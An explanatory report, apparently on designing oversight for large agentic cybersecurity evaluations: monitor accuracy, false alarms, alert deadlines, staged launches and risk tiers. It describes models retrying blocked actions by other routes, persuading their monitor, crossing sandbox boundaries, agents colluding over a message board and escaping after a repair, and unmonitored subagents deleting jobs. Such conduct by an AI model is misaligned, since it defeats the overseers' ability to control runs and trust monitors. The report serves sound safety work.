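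The auto-mode classifier's low score for the internal research model may have come from its instructions not to block the intended actions of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's ordinary cybersecurity classifiers, by contrast, would have stopped all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens because the prompt described an attack. Even without the prompt, they flagged more than 40% of the models' turns. A monitor for a hacking evaluation needs a list of permitted targets so it can distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

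Anthropic's newer live monitors did better, but the company built them after these incidents, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar ones. Attacking the monitors deliberately is a harder test. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks early in 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

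### Monitors that can end a run

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person when it detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access. Ending the task matters because some models keep trying after a block. When Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 after an auto-mode block, the model often attempted a similar action in a different way.

Checking every action slows a run. If a live monitor needs two seconds for each of 600 tool calls, a two-hour run takes 20 minutes longer. The evaluator can reduce this delay by using a fast rule to check harmless commands, such as listing a folder, and sending only the others to a model.

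False alarms are a bigger problem when a monitor can end runs. With a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 actions, a monitor would wrongly stop 45% of 600-action runs. At one in 100,000, it would stop 0.6%. Longer runs are more likely to be stopped, so leaving out the stopped runs distorts the score. Pausing a run until someone reviews the alarm avoids both problems, provided they respond before the run's time limit or credentials expire.

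METR recommends human approval of tool calls for high-risk runs, but people can't approve every call at scale. If 500 live runs each make 300 tool calls an hour, people would have to approve 150,000 calls an hour. At one minute per call, that would take 2,500 people working without a break. Approval is practical for a few kinds of action, such as sending data to an outside site.

Alerts also need a deadline and a default decision. OpenAI now aims for its monitors of the models' reasoning to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a system that stops an evaluation if nobody responds.

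A pause can come up to an hour after detection. Wijk and colleagues found that in the July incident, more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. A pause within an hour would probably have come soon enough to limit the cooperation, but too late to prevent an individual harmful request. Preventing that requires a monitor that blocks actions automatically.

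### Pressure to keep going

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. People had to judge each environment that the automated checks flagged, and faulty environments began arriving faster than staff could fix or remove them.

In April, Anthropic froze changes to its main training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. That same month, it began moving staff, including about 150 product engineers, from other work to security. Anthropic says this effort overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside partners.

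On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that an evaluation could continue even though its agents were exchanging messages through the package server. The advice shows that the default was to continue while the situation was still unclear. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, so it doesn't prove that staff were protecting a schedule.

Stopping the runs would have been a small loss compared with what followed. Stopping 500 half-finished runs would waste about $460 if they cost as much as those in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. OpenAI would have lost more, because its evaluation was larger and its runs were much longer. But on July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack. An earlier pause might not have prevented this, because agents found another way out even after the July repair.

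Convenience can weaken oversight without anyone deciding to accept a risk. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started subagents with permission checks turned off, and Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the agent nor its subagents. Anthropic found out only after a subagent deleted many jobs. The company believes the deletion was a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

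### How fast to run

One answer is to slow down until review keeps pace. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused cybersecurity evaluations after their incidents. When runs launch more slowly, fewer repeat a fault before someone finds it. But if nobody reviews the early runs, running the same 4,000 over a week instead of 16 hours spreads out the exposure without reducing it.

A staged launch gets most of the benefit with much less delay. The evaluator launches 40 runs, reviews all of them and then starts the other 3,960. If the sandboxes have unintended internet access, a connection test in the first run will reveal it. If agents misbehave in one run in 12, as in UK AISI's challenge, the first 40 have a 97% chance of including a case. The evaluator waits about two extra hours for the runs, plus the time for review. A problem that occurs once in 23,500 runs will almost certainly not appear in the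 first 40, so the evaluator still needs to monitor the rest.

Automated review can cover every run without reducing the scale of evaluations, but it doesn't make each review reliable. OpenAI intends to monitor the models' reasoning in every workload that uses tools, and Anthropic has extended offline monitoring to most of its internal use of agents. No human team could read that much. But the Mythos 5 result shows that a model can persuade its monitor, and every run that uses the same monitor has the same blind spot.

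Reserving the closest review for high-risk tasks makes the best use of people's time, as long as the evaluator can tell which tasks those are. A task's subject is a poor guide to its risk. According to OpenAI, an agent there was filling in a spreadsheet on May 8 when it tried to make the package server fetch source files it couldn't reach from the internet. Anthropic later gave models ordinary coding tasks in simulated sandboxes that they could finish only by crossing the sandbox's boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it about 60% of the time.

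What a run can reach is a better guide to its risk. An evaluator can classify runs by their network access, credentials, shared services and missing safeguards, and treat tasks that may be impossible as riskier. These levels of oversight would suit the 4,000-run example:

| Run | Minimum oversight |
|---|---|
| Sealed sandbox, no shared services | Complete records, rules on every run, one automated reading of each transcript |
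| Shared services or a few permitted websites | Also a live monitor, a staged launch and human review of every flagged run |
| Open internet access, or a model without its usual safeguards | Also human approval for actions that affect outsiders, and no more live runs than reviewers can handle |

The queue limit then applies mainly to the last group. With one reviewer, a 10% flag rate and two-hour runs, fewer than 80 runs in that group can be live at once. The sealed runs can continue at full speed, because reading their transcripts late is much less likely to expose anyone outside the evaluation to harm.
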